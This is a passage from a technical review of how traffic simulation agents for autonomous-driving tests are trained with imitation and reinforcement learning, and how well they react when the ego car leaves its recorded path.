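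NOMAD uses a forward penalty with a weight of 0.08. The penalty discourages the policy from dropping actions that were common in Boston, but the reward can still override it where the new roads require different actions. The task reward covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road. Wang and colleagues evaluated each policy on 800 recorded Singapore scenes.

| Policy | Goals reached | Realism score |
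|---|---|---|
| Boston clone | 42% | 0.680 |
| Clone of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore, no anchor | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions from different stages of training, and the more successful versions were slightly less realistic. Increasing the penalty favoured realism over reaching goals, and reducing it did the reverse. Self-play on Boston roads did not produce the same improvement in Singapore, so training on the Singapore map mattered. A policy that also trained on human driving from Singapore did only slightly better than NOMAD.

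Wang and colleagues used some recorded data, though no demonstrations. The map lacked speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed among the logged vehicles in each map segment as a proxy. They also estimated traffic density from logs, although moderate errors in that estimate made little difference. In practice, public records could supply both speed limits and traffic density.

Wang and colleagues mixed policies from five training runs to check whether the agents had learned conventions that work only with copies of themselves. Success and realism were almost the same as when each policy drove among its own copies. They attribute this to the human anchor, but all five runs shared the same anchor and starting policy, and they did not run the same test on unanchored agents. When the other cars replayed logs instead, NOMAD reached fewer goals but still did much better than the Boston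 clone.

Most of the improvement came from following the new roads. The share of cars that failed after leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that failed after a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The map component of the realism score rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, the interaction component stayed roughly level, and the kinematic component fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

As with TerraZero, the agents could probably learn to keep left in Singapore from the map alone, because the generator placed cars in their proper lanes and chose goals by following those lanes forward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot learn local driving culture from a map. If drivers in Singapore leave different gaps or give way differently at a merge, the agents cannot learn those habits from the Boston anchor or from other copies of the policy either.

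## What does reinforcement learning add to an imitation model?

Anchored self-play starts from a reward and uses human data to constrain the policy. Fine-tuning instead starts from a model trained to imitate the logs, then corrects its mistakes with further training as it drives in simulation. Because the model already drives much as people do, it needs far less simulated training than a policy trained from scratch.

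Fine-tuning with a reward trains the model in the situations that its own driving leads to (closed-loop training), and lets us train for aims that imitation can't express. Imitation raises the probability of each recorded action, but a collision results from many actions by several cars, so a model can't learn to avoid it from any single recorded action. CAT-K also uses closed-loop training, but without a reward. To judge what reinforcement learning adds, we need to separate the effect of closed-loop training from the effect of the reward.

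### Imitation with a penalty for infractions

An early combination came from the self-driving company Waabi in 2023. Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, looked for the policy closest to human driving among those that commit no infractions. Their method, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), turns this constraint into a weighted penalty and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t d(x_t,\hat x_t)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

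Here $d$ is the distance between the logged state $x_t$ and the simulated state $\hat x_t$, and $r_t$ is −1 when a car collides or leaves the road and 0 otherwise. RTR minimises the first term, a trajectory loss, by sending gradients through the equations of motion, and uses PPO for the second. Both terms apply throughout training, rather than in an imitation stage followed by a reward stage.

Motorway logs contain few dangerous moments, so the team generated more. Safety engineers wrote 25 templates for events such as a sudden cut-in or hard braking. A program then varied the positions, speeds and triggers to produce 333 scenes, about half of them for training. In each scene, a scripted car creates the danger. No human drove these scenes, so the trajectory loss can't be computed and only the infraction penalty applies.

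| Training | Collisions, logged scenes | Distance from the log after 5 s | Collisions, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.89% | 4.5 m | 12.1% |
| RTR | 0.38% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |
| RTR with a frozen imitation model in place of the logs | 0.38–0.42% | 15.2–25.7 m | 5.0–5.1% |

On the logged scenes, the margins of error for the first two collision rates overlap. On the generated scenes, the difference is far too large to be noise. It persisted on 84 scenes from templates kept out of training, where collisions fell from 11.8% to 5.0%. The reward was therefore most useful where there was nothing to imitate. The comparison changes the reward and the scenes together, but the scenes clearly mattered, because the policy did not improve in the same way when the team replaced the generated scenes with extra copies of difficult logged ones.

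The two versions in the last row of the table used a KL penalty towards a frozen imitation model, much as anchored self-play does. They avoided collisions about as well on the logged scenes but ended up much further from the recorded positions. Zhang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the frozen model's errors did more harm than measuring distance to a log from which the simulation had already diverged. Such errors add up quickly at motorway speeds, since a car that drives 3 m/s too slowly is 15 metres behind after five seconds.

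Another, indirect test of realism is to train a forecasting model on simulated traffic and measure its error on real recordings. A model trained on 589 scenes generated by RTR had an error of 1.58 metres, compared with 1.75 metres for the same number of scenes from imitation alone and 15.42 metres for reinforcement learning alone. Policies trained only on the reward had learned to slow down to avoid trouble, and a forecasting model trained on such traffic predicts that real drivers will slow down too.

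### Waymo's two-stage version

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, separated the stages. They cloned a tokenised model from WOMD, let it control every agent in a scene, and fine-tuned it with the reward

$$r_t = -\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]$$

With the preferred weight of $\lambda = 2$, the reward penalises a step spent overlapping another road user as much as a step spent two metres from the logged position. It has no term for leaving the road. Training used REINFORCE, a simpler and older algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action, compares the total with the batch average, and makes the action more probable if the total was above average and less probable if below.

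The table shows results for their smaller model, with one million parameters, on the 2023 version of WOSAC, where the logs score 0.722.

| Training | Realism score | Collision score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.490 | 0.544 | 6.33 m |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.320 | 0.239 | 7.79 m |
| Imitation, then $\lambda = 0$ | 0.590 | 0.834 | 2.41 m |
| Imitation, then $\lambda = 2$ | 0.597 | 0.863 | 2.44 m |
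| Imitation, then $\lambda = 10$ | 0.594 | 0.831 | 3.06 m |

With the same reward, a model trained from scratch drove poorly, while one trained first by imitation drove much better. Fine-tuning raised the collision score by 0.319, and 0.290 of that came without any collision penalty ($\lambda = 0$), when the model learned only to stay near the log. Recorded cars rarely collide, so a model that stops drifting from their paths also avoids most of its crashes. The penalty added a small further gain, which disappeared when $\lambda$ was set to 10. Peng and colleagues suggest that distance from the log gives the model a signal at every step, whereas collisions are rarer and give a noisier signal.

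In RLFTSim, by contrast, a distance reward did not improve SMART's realism, probably because the two models behaved differently before reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues' cloned model was on average more than six metres from the log and tended to drift off course, so moving back towards the log was usually an improvement. SMART was about 2.6 metres from the log on average, and much of that distance may have come from ordinary differences in speed and route that do not need correcting.

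Fine-tuning the larger model, which has ten million parameters, raised its realism score from 0.549 to 0.608. The collision score rose from 0.673 to 0.877 and the off-road score from 0.655 to 0.825. All four kinematic scores fell, most clearly the one for angular speed, which went from 0.502 to 0.455. The realism score rose even though the agents turned less like people, because it gives more weight to crashes and road departures than to kinematics.

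### A controlled comparison on motorways

Most of these projects changed the network, the data and the training method together. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues at Bosch changed only the training method. They trained one network design in many ways on drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits, cut into 5,750 ten-second scenes. In the tests, the policy controlled about 26 vehicles per scene.

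The table gives averages over five training runs. The discriminator rows show results for a form of adversarial imitation in which gradients flow through the simulation. The last column compares the distributions of simulated and recorded acceleration, and is zero if they match.

| Training | Collisions | Off-road | ADE | Acceleration mismatch (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with a lane-change rule | 0.80% | 0% | 5.31 m | 17.6 |
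| Cloning | 3.10% | 4.36% | 4.15 m | 12.5 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m | 1.1 |
| Closed-loop imitation + collision loss | 0.39% | 2.52% | 3.57 m | 2.5 |
| Closed-loop imitation + discriminator | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m | 0.9 |
| Closed-loop imitation + discriminator + collision loss | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m | 2.4 |

Moving from cloning to closed-loop imitation, without any reward, cut collisions by a factor of six and improved every other measure. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' result for $\lambda = 0$. Adding a collision loss to the version with a discriminator then more than halved the remaining collisions, but it almost quadrupled off-road driving and made accelerations less realistic. The loss penalises only overlap with other cars, so swerving off the road can reduce it.

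Bitzer and colleagues call this term a reinforcement loss, but they train their policies directly on its gradient rather than by trial and error. Their result is therefore evidence of how a collision penalty affects driving, but not of whether PPO or REINFORCE is a good way to train on one.

They also trained each closed-loop method with one learning car among replayed drivers. When the resulting policy controlled all the cars, the version with a discriminator collided in 0.65% of cases, compared with 0.39% after training among other learning agents. With the collision loss added, the rates were 1.28% and 0.17%, respectively. A policy trained only among replayed human drivers doesn't encounter the small errors its own copies make, a problem PS-GAIL had addressed seven years earlier.

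Without a discriminator, policies trained on the collision loss had the same collision rate whether they trained among learning agents or beside replayed cars, but those trained beside replayed cars left the road less often. In this setting, the ADE of policies trained among learning agents also varied by more than three metres between runs. The comparison does not separate the effect of reactivity from the effect of more training data, because a scene with many learning cars supplies many more examples of driving than a scene with one.

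### Training on the benchmark score

Collision penalties reduce collisions at the expense of other aspects of realism, so two recent methods use the WOSAC realism score as the reward. The score covers speed, spacing and position on the road as well as infractions. It depends on histogram counts, so it has no useful gradient and a model can't learn from it by ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning can use it because it needs only the score's value.

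Pei, Shi and Shen's SMART-R1, from September 2025, takes its name and its alternating stages from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Training begins with 64 passes through the data by ordinary cloning. Sixteen passes of CAT-K follow, then reinforcement learning, then another sixteen passes of CAT-K. In the reinforcement stage the model drives all the agents through a scene, the official metric gives the result a score $r$, and the advantage is

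$$A = r - 0.77$$

The model already scored about 0.77 on average, so reinforcement learning shifts probability from driving that scores below that to driving that scores above it. A KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the previous stage's model. The last CAT-K stage is meant to repair any damage the reinforcement stage has done to the model's match with the logs.

A fixed threshold does not account for differences between scenes. In an easy scene every rollout may score 0.85, so training reinforces all of them, while in a scene with a faulty log it discourages everything the model does. These effects cancel out on average but add noise. Comparing several rollouts of the same scene would avoid this, but when Pei and colleagues tried such a method, the score fell from 0.7734 to 0.7701. With PPO it was lower still, at 0.7611. They attribute the first drop to bias from the sampled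 rollouts and the second to the difficulty of estimating how good each situation is.

They tested the stages on a 2% sample of the validation scenes.

| Stages after cloning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 |
| CAT-K | 0.7734 |
| CAT-K, CAT-K | 0.7730 |
| CAT-K, reinforcement learning | 0.7740 |
| CAT-K, reinforcement learning, CAT-K | 0.7746 |

The order of these results supports the design, but the differences between them are tiny. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 for similar models on the full validation set, which implies roughly 0.0023 on a sample fifty times smaller. All the models drove the same scenes, so comparisons between them are more precise than that figure suggests, but Pei and colleagues give no error for the differences. Changing the threshold to 0.78 lowered the final score, measured after reinforcement learning, from 0.7740 to 0.7727,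 a drop twice as large as the gain from reinforcement learning.

The full test set is better evidence. On it, the cloned model scored 0.7814, the model with CAT-K alone 0.7846 and SMART-R1 0.7858, so CAT-K's supervised closed-loop training supplied almost three-quarters of the total gain. It also supplied nearly all of the improvement on the speed feature. Reinforcement learning and the final stage added the rest of the total gain, about 60% of it from the off-road feature.

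### Which rollout earned the score?

RLFTSim (Ahmadi et al., CVPR 2026) addresses a different problem. The metric gives one score to a whole group of rollouts. If every rollout receives that score as its reward, good and bad rollouts in the same group are rewarded equally.

Their solution is to measure how the score changes when one rollout is left out. If $S_{-i}$ is the score of the group without rollout $i$, and the group has $N$ rollouts, the reward is

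$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} - S_{-i}$$

Suppose a scene has four rollouts.

| Rollout left out | Score of the other three | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.03 |

The average of the four scores is 0.72. Removing rollout 1 lowers the score to 0.70, so that rollout helped the group and its reward is positive. Removing rollout 4 raises the score to 0.75, so its reward is negative. The rewards always add up to zero, so the rollouts in an easy scene can't all be reinforced.

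Subtracting $S_{-i}$ doesn't change the average training update, because the term doesn't depend on rollout $i$. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that training with these rewards raises the expected score of a group of $N-1$ rollouts. They call the difference between $N-1$ and $N$ negligible for large groups, but they trained with groups of four. The model was therefore trained to score well in groups of three, while the benchmark uses 32. With so few rollouts the histograms have more empty bins, so training probably favours typical behaviour more than the benchmark does.

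They also show that the variance of this reward falls with the square of the group size, whereas it stays roughly constant if the metric scores each rollout alone. Part of that fall occurs because each rollout has less effect on the score of a larger group, which shrinks the useful signal along with the noise. Their direct comparison of five rewards is more informative. They fine-tuned the same SMART model with each reward and tested the resulting models on the full validation set of 44,097 scenes.

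| Reward | Realism score | Map score | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SMART) | 0.7804 | 0.9167 | 1.302 m |
| Realism, leave-one-out | 0.7830 | 0.9182 | 1.315 m |
| Realism, each rollout scored alone | 0.7821 | 0.9169 | 1.323 m |
| minADE | 0.7801 | 0.9161 | 1.320 m |
| Collisions, off-road and distance | 0.7803 | 0.9162 | 1.331 m |
| Collisions and off-road | 0.7786 | 0.9117 | 1.346 m |

The leave-one-out reward did best, and its lead over every other model was statistically significant in scene-by-scene tests. Scoring each rollout against others from the same scene also helped, although a similar method failed for Pei and colleagues. The two teams started from different models and constrained them differently, so the failure may be due more to tuning than to the principle.

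The penalty for collisions and leaving the road lowered the realism score by 0.0018 on the full set, but had not changed it on the smaller sample of 8,800 scenes. Almost all of the drop came from the map features, even though the penalty was meant to keep cars on the road. This is probably because some recorded cars leave the mapped road, so a model that stays on it gives those recordings a lower probability.

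On the test set, RLFTSim raised SMART's score from 0.7824 to 0.7867, ahead of CAT-K at 0.7856. These figures are slightly higher than the official ones because Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model a perfect score for obeying traffic lights, a feature that older entries lack. The same adjustment would raise SMART-R1 from 0.7858 to 0.7867, tying it with RLFTSim. The team also reran CAT-K from the same starting model. On the sample of 8,800 scenes, the best scores were 0.7818 for RLFTSim and 0.7810 for CAT-K. RLFTSim scored higher on interactions between road users, and CAT-K scored higher on motion and position on the map.

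Reinforcement learning helped a weak model much more, but not enough to replace further imitation training. SMART scored 0.7507 on that sample after one pass through the imitation data, and RLFTSim raised the score to 0.7642. With 32 passes of imitation and no reinforcement learning, SMART scored 0.7769.

### Rewards from preferences

A reward can also come from people's judgements of which traffic looks real. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) generated five continuations of each of 500 recorded scenes and asked people to pick the most realistic or reject them all. When the raters rejected all five, the recording counted as the preferred version. The researchers trained a reward model to score the preferred traffic higher, then fine-tuned an existing traffic model on its original loss together with this score.

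In tests on 100 scenes, the share of agents that crashed or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%, and accelerations became closer to recorded ones. The same reward model also improved two other traffic models that it had never scored in training, but by less. Results were mixed when the traffic model also had to follow instructions. With assigned goal points, failures fell from 38.7% to 34.1%, but accelerations became less realistic.

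Comparing simulations by hand is slow when a scene holds many cars. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, timed five people and found that comparing a pair of simulations took 0.7 seconds with one agent and 42 seconds with eighty. Ranking enough pairs for their experiment would have taken one person 633 days, so they used the logs instead of human judgement. Their model generated 64 rollouts for each scene, and a program ranked these by how closely their speeds, clearances, collisions and similar features matched the log. Training then made the 16 closest rollouts more probable relative to the 16 furthest from the log.

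This raised the realism score from 0.721 to 0.739 on an earlier version of the metric, with nearly all of the gain in the map features. Ranking by plain distance from the log lowered the score to 0.714, and treating the log as good and everything the model generated as bad left it at 0.720. In a separate test, a classifier trained to tell logged driving from generated driving had mostly learned to recognise smooth motion. It scored a car stuck in the road with a smooth trajectory higher than one that drove sensibly with a slight zigzag.

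*RIFT* (2025) applies comparisons of this kind in a different simulator, CARLA, where it fine-tunes a model trained by imitation on nuPlan. The scenes are built around the vehicle under test. At each step the model proposes several trajectories for each background vehicle it controls, and training favours those whose reward is high relative to the rest of the group. Because the method compares trajectories proposed for the same traffic situation with one another, it doesn't need a logged future to compare them with.

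### Better driving, or a better score?

Tian and Goel directly tested for over-optimisation, in which a model improves on its training signal while getting worse at what the signal stands for. They measured the model's KL divergence from its starting point and the change in its realism score. With only one ranking for every two scenes, realism fell as the model diverged. With more rankings, the same amount of divergence improved realism, but realism fell again if training went on too long.

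They could detect this because they trained on one measure and evaluated with another. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim both train on the realism score and report it as a result, so a model that exploited a weakness in the metric would still score well.

The metric has exploitable weaknesses. Suppose a recorded driver spends four seconds at 11 m/s and four at 14 m/s. If half the rollouts hold 11 m/s throughout and the other half hold 14 m/s, the pooled speeds match the recording perfectly. The speed score is 0.5, the same as for 32 exact copies of the log, although no simulated car ever changes speed. The acceleration feature would detect some of this, but its weight is only 0.05.

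Large-scale gaming of this kind is unlikely in the published models, because both teams limit how far training can move them from the original model. RLFTSim aims for a KL divergence of 0.01. For a single decision, that is enough to shift a 50–50 choice between braking and carrying on to about 57–43. This limit protects the behaviour learned from human data, and it partly explains why the gains are so small.

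There is some evidence besides the total score that driving improved. RLFTSim reduced collisions about as much as simple penalties did, but without making the rest of the driving less typical. This evidence is limited because collisions make up a quarter of the score, and training and testing used the same kinds of scenes, logs and scored features.

Ahmadi and colleagues call their target, the realism score, a proxy and write that its saturation "may partly reflect inadequacies in the metric itself" rather than near-perfect simulators. Their best model's score levelled off within a single pass through the data, still well below the score of a replayed log. More training on the same score is unlikely to show whether the remaining gap comes from the driving or the metric. A test like Waabi's forecasting test would be a better check, because its result depended on real recordings and on a task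 the traffic agents had never trained for.

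## Do realistic agents react well to a car that leaves the log?

Suppose that in the log, the ego car waits on a slip road while another car passes on the motorway at a steady 25 m/s. Two sim agents could both reproduce the passing car exactly. But if the ego merges instead of waiting, one agent might brake to make room while the other drives into it. We can't tell from the log which agent behaves like the passing car's driver, because no car merged in front of her in the recording.

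Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, describe this problem using Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The easiest task is predicting what usually follows an observed situation. Predicting the general effect of making the ego merge is harder, and working out what would have happened in one particular episode is harder still. That last outcome can't be observed in real driving, because each episode happens under only one ego action. The team instead reran the same scene in CARLA with a different ego action. They covered only about the first second, when other drivers have little time to react, and kept the other cars on predetermined paths, so their method doesn't address how those drivers would respond.

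A planner test usually needs agents that respond to a merging ego as drivers in general would, not as one particular driver would have. Other logs contain merging cars from which a model can learn such responses. However, people often merge after seeing that the car behind is slowing or leaving a gap. A model trained on these scenes may predict that cars will also slow down for a planner that merges without looking. Zhang, Cui and colleagues state the general condition that a prediction based on an observed action gives the effect of imposing that action only if the action carries no extra information about the scene. Agents trained on logs could therefore give way more readily than real drivers.

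### How ReactSim-Bench moves the ego off the log

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests sim agents against an ego that behaves differently from the recorded car. The benchmark has 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, each with one second of history and eight seconds to simulate. The model under test controls the other road users. The ego follows a fixed path, which the model observes only as it unfolds.

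To create these paths, the team picked scenes in which other vehicles were near the ego or closing in on it. They ran Diffusion Planner, a model that turns random noise into varied trajectories, 16 times per scene. They removed its navigation instructions and increased its randomness so it would try different manoeuvres. Automatic filters discarded paths that stayed too close to the log, left the drivable area, required impossible motion, hardly affected other traffic, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People then inspected the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene, accepting only those that created a conflict the other drivers could reasonably avoid.

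In 937 scenes, the ego roughly follows its recorded path but at different speeds, for example by stopping or arriving sooner. In 900 it shifts sideways, as in a lane change, and in 799 it heads in another direction, such as turning where the recorded car went straight. When the other road users replay the log, they collide with the ego in 83% of scenes. The time to collision drops below half a second in 98%.

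The main metric is the average number of vehicles per scene that are at fault in a collision with the ego. A vehicle is at fault if it hits a stopped ego, strikes the ego with its front bumper, or has already left the road. It is not at fault if it has stopped or if the ego is behind it. A stricter metric counts the vehicles whose time to collision with the ego drops below half a second. Other metrics cover collisions between agents, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, accelerating or braking harder than 6 m/s², and turning too tightly.

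The team trained six models on the same nuPlan data. MTR is a motion forecasting model, CTG and VBD generate traffic by diffusion, and the other three are tokenised models. For comparison, each model also simulated the scenes while controlling the ego vehicle, as in WOSAC.

| Traffic model | At-fault collisions, ego off the log | Near-collisions, ego off the log | At-fault collisions, model drives the ego | ADE, model drives the ego |
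|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | 1.538 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.948 | 0.253 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 0.228 | 0.471 | 0.082 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.582 | 0.078 | 2.55 m |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.398 | 0.013 | 0.80 m |
| CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.403 | 0.010 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.417 | 0.010 | 0.83 m |

### Why collisions rise more than tenfold

The three tokenised models avoid about 86% of the at-fault collisions that occur under log replay, so their agents do respond to the ego. But their collision counts are still 11 to 15 times higher than when the models drive the ego themselves.

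When one model controls every vehicle, an agent may speed up because the model predicts that the ego will turn off, and the ego probably will, since the model controls it too. An ego controlled by a different system may carry straight on, and the agent can correct its mistake only at its next decision. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also attribute poor reactions to training on logs, because an ego that leaves the log creates situations unlike those in the data. In one scene, the ego joins a main road earlier than the recorded car did. CTG's car on the main road stays close to its recorded motion and hits the ego. CAT-K's car slows down too little and also collides, while TrajTok's brakes in time.

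The increase still overstates how much reactivity the models lack. The team selected the off-log paths because they cause conflicts, whereas models that drive the ego stay close to a recording in which people had already avoided any conflict. The off-log ego also keeps to its path even when it is about to collide, so the other driver must avoid the crash alone. Some attentive people would probably crash in these scenes too. Without a human collision rate for the same scenes, we can't tell how far 0.14 is from good driving.

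### Realism separates weak models from strong ones, but not the strong ones from each other

CAT-K improves on SMART when the model drives the ego. Kinematic likelihood, which measures how well speeds and accelerations match the log, rises from 0.351 to 0.365, and at-fault collisions fall from 0.0125 to 0.0095 per scene. When the ego leaves the log, CAT-K has 0.1426 collisions per scene and SMART has 0.1419, or about 376 and 374 over the whole benchmark. Two collisions are too few to show a difference, although Zhang, Peng and colleagues call CAT-K slightly worse. The similar results are unsurprising, since CAT-K fine-tuning gives agents little practice with an ego that has left its path.

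Realism is still a useful guide to large differences between models. The three models with the highest kinematic likelihood also have the fewest at-fault collisions. MTR is the main exception. Its ADE is three times SMART's, but it has almost as few collisions. However, it has many more near-collisions, and its vehicles turn too tightly in 14% of steps, compared with 5% for SMART.

The agents may have avoided some collisions through physically impossible manoeuvres. SMART's and CAT-K's vehicles exceed the acceleration limit in about 10% of steps and TrajTok's in 3%, compared with 0.2% in the logs. VBD's vehicles almost never exceed it, and VBD has more collisions than the tokenised models. Jumps between motion tokens could also cause these violations, so it isn't clear how many collisions the agents avoided by braking harder than a real car can.

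### How often should an agent replan?

All six models replanned twice a second in the main test. At that rate, an agent travelling at 15 m/s covers up to 7.5 metres before it can respond to a change in the ego's movement, compared with up to 30 metres if it replanned every two seconds. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions and near-collisions, because the agents had more recent information about the ego.

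On WOSAC, frequent replanning can lower the score. Earlier work found higher realism when models replanned less than once every two seconds, although the competition's rules don't allow intervals that long. The model controls all the vehicles there, so it never has to react to an outside driver, and each new plan is another chance to add an error. Tuning the interval for the realism meta-metric could therefore make agents slower to react to a real planner. But the shortest interval isn't best for every model, because errors also build up when the ego leaves the log.

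### The agent that always gives way

Traffic that stopped and never moved again would be useless, but it would score almost perfectly on ReactSim-Bench, which does not measure progress and never counts a stopped vehicle as at fault. Suppose every simulated car braked at 5 m/s² from the start of the scene. A car travelling at 15 m/s would stop in three seconds, within the acceleration limit, on the road and facing the right way. Once stopped, it would not be closing on anything, so it would have no time-to-collision value.

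A less extreme agent might drive normally but give way whenever the ego pushes in. The benchmark rewards this too, although real drivers sometimes keep their speed or close the gap. Rule-based traffic has a version of this fault. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), which adds learned traffic to nuPlan, IDM had the lowest collision and off-road rates of the models compared, but its cars kept a longer time to collision than real traffic does.

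*Apollo World* (2026), from Baidu's robotaxi business, shows how much the collision rate can depend on a single setting. By default, its traffic model takes the most probable motion token. A tester can instead sample from the most likely tokens, favouring either gentle movements that keep clear of the ego or bold ones that come close to it. On scenes with dense interactions, the same trained model hit the ego in 2.1% of cases at the most cautious setting, 3.8% by default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. The cautious setting would score best on a benchmark based on collisions, but these rates don't measure how close each setting is to human driving.

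One way to penalise over-yielding would be to measure how often agents give way where people usually do, and how often they give way where people usually keep going. Measuring progress would catch a car that stops for no reason, but it could also penalise one that waits as a person would.

### Tests with an outside planner

A fixed ego path tests only half of an interaction, because a real planner also reacts to the agents. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) lets independent planners drive the ego through nuPlan scenes. Its traffic model uses a second model's forecasts of where a laser scanner will detect objects. The traffic model learns by imitation, without reinforcement learning, yet its WOSAC score of 0.7865 is level with the best models trained with reinforcement learning.

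When a separate planner drove the ego, the ego and the traffic collided much less often with AutoWorld than with Nexus, an earlier diffusion model. The collision rates were 10.5% for AutoWorld and 34.5% for Nexus with a rule-based planner, and 13.1% and 38.3% with a learned one. However, AutoWorld's agents spent about 13% of the time off the road with both planners, compared with 6% when AutoWorld also drove the ego. Some may have left the road to avoid the planner's car, which would lower the collision rate without showing that they reacted well.

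The comparison includes only one other traffic model and does not assign fault for collisions. A reckless planner would raise the collision rate however well the agents drove, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how well the agents drive. These rates also can't be compared with ReactSim-Bench's counts, which include only at-fault collisions in scenes selected for conflict.

Baidu's team tested Apollo World's agents with the software that drives its robotaxis. They switched off a fallback planner that normally takes over when an agent's next move fails a safety check. Ordinary scenes finished without a collision 92.3% of the time with replayed traffic and 98.9% of the time with reactive traffic. The reactive agents avoided 86.5% of the collisions that occurred under replay. In dangerous scenes where replay always ended in a collision, they avoided 93.7%. The agents do get out of the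 way, but these figures don't show whether they do so as often as people would.

### Does reinforcement learning improve the response?

None of the models in ReactSim-Bench uses reinforcement learning, so the benchmark can't be used to answer this question. Apollo World is trained with behaviour cloning, then supervised closed-loop fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning with PPO. The PPO stage penalises collisions, small gaps, hitting obstacles, leaving the recorded path and driving more slowly than the recorded car. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. The table gives results for four-second simulations of ordinary scenes.

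| Training so far | ADE | All collisions | Collisions with the ego | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.79 m | 1.60% | 0.34% | 77.3% |
| Plus supervised closed-loop training | 0.74 m | 1.51% | 0.32% | 81.4% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 0.78 m | 0.60% | 0.07% | 83.4% |

Reinforcement learning cut collisions with the ego by almost four-fifths and increased ADE by 4 centimetres. The agents also reached slightly more of their goals, so they did not avoid collisions simply by stopping. But the team reports a comparison of training stages only for its offline evaluation on recorded driving data, not for its tests with the robotaxi software, so it remains unknown how much reinforcement learning helps once the ego leaves the log.

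Waabi's 2023 motorway experiments provide more direct evidence. Penalising infractions and adding dangerous training scenes together more than halved collisions when scripted cars staged unfamiliar types of event. Ahmadi and colleagues show a similar improvement in one example, where a car entering a roundabout hits a pedestrian under the pretrained model but not after reinforcement learning. However, their model controlled everyone in the scene.

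Another approach rewards the timing of an interaction. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model by imitation, then uses reinforcement learning to make small corrections to its movements. The reward depends on how long a driver spends adjusting speed, and on the time to collision and closing speed at the start and end of that adjustment. The model also ignores vehicles the driver couldn't see, so an agent does not brake for a car hidden behind a lorry.

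At a junction recorded by drone, the model's distributions of these five quantities were 40–87% closer to the recorded ones than SMART's, by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The SMART baseline used placeholder map inputs, which probably weakened it. Like SPACeR's likelihood reward, this reward favours always choosing the most common behaviour, although limits on the corrections and a bonus for varied actions make that less likely. The model was both trained and evaluated by comparison with logs, so good results do not show that its timing stays human when the ego does something new.

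Reinforcement learning can also make an agent respond to the ego in ways that most drivers never would. *WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design for two kinds of traffic. The ordinary cars learn by imitation, while the adversarial ones learn with PPO to approach the ego and hit it. The adversarial cars are highly reactive to the ego's movements, but realistic traffic needs a reward that favours the response a person would make. No log records that response for an ego that has left its logged path.

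### What people find plausible

In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how simulated road users respond when the ego car leaves the log. ReactDrive generates driving video and learns from recorded trajectories and images, without reinforcement learning. In a blind test, participants compared pairs of videos that started from the same scene and used the same altered ego manoeuvre, such as a lane change or sudden stop. They preferred ReactDrive's road users to those of five other video models in 598 of 623 comparisons (96.0%).

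This is good evidence that ReactDrive's traffic looks more sensible than its competitors', but a preference between two videos doesn't show that either one reacts as human drivers would. Participants also preferred ReactDrive's picture quality in 91.8% of comparisons. In some of the competing videos, vehicles lost their shape or appeared from nowhere, which makes their reactions hard to judge. ReactDrive also receives the ego's whole future path before it predicts how other vehicles will move. A simulated driver could therefore start braking before the ego shows any sign of changing lanes, and a viewer might mistake this for attentive driving.

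### What people actually do

Driving simulators can show how people respond when the same situation develops differently. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which 50 licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual reality headset. Each driver met an automated car at a four-way junction, and the car matched the driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car never yielded, another always did, and a third decided with the help of a network trained on encounters between human drivers. The last column in the table comes from adding up the published trial counts.

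| Automated car | Trials | Human driver went first |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Decides as human drivers do | 200 | 58% |
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |

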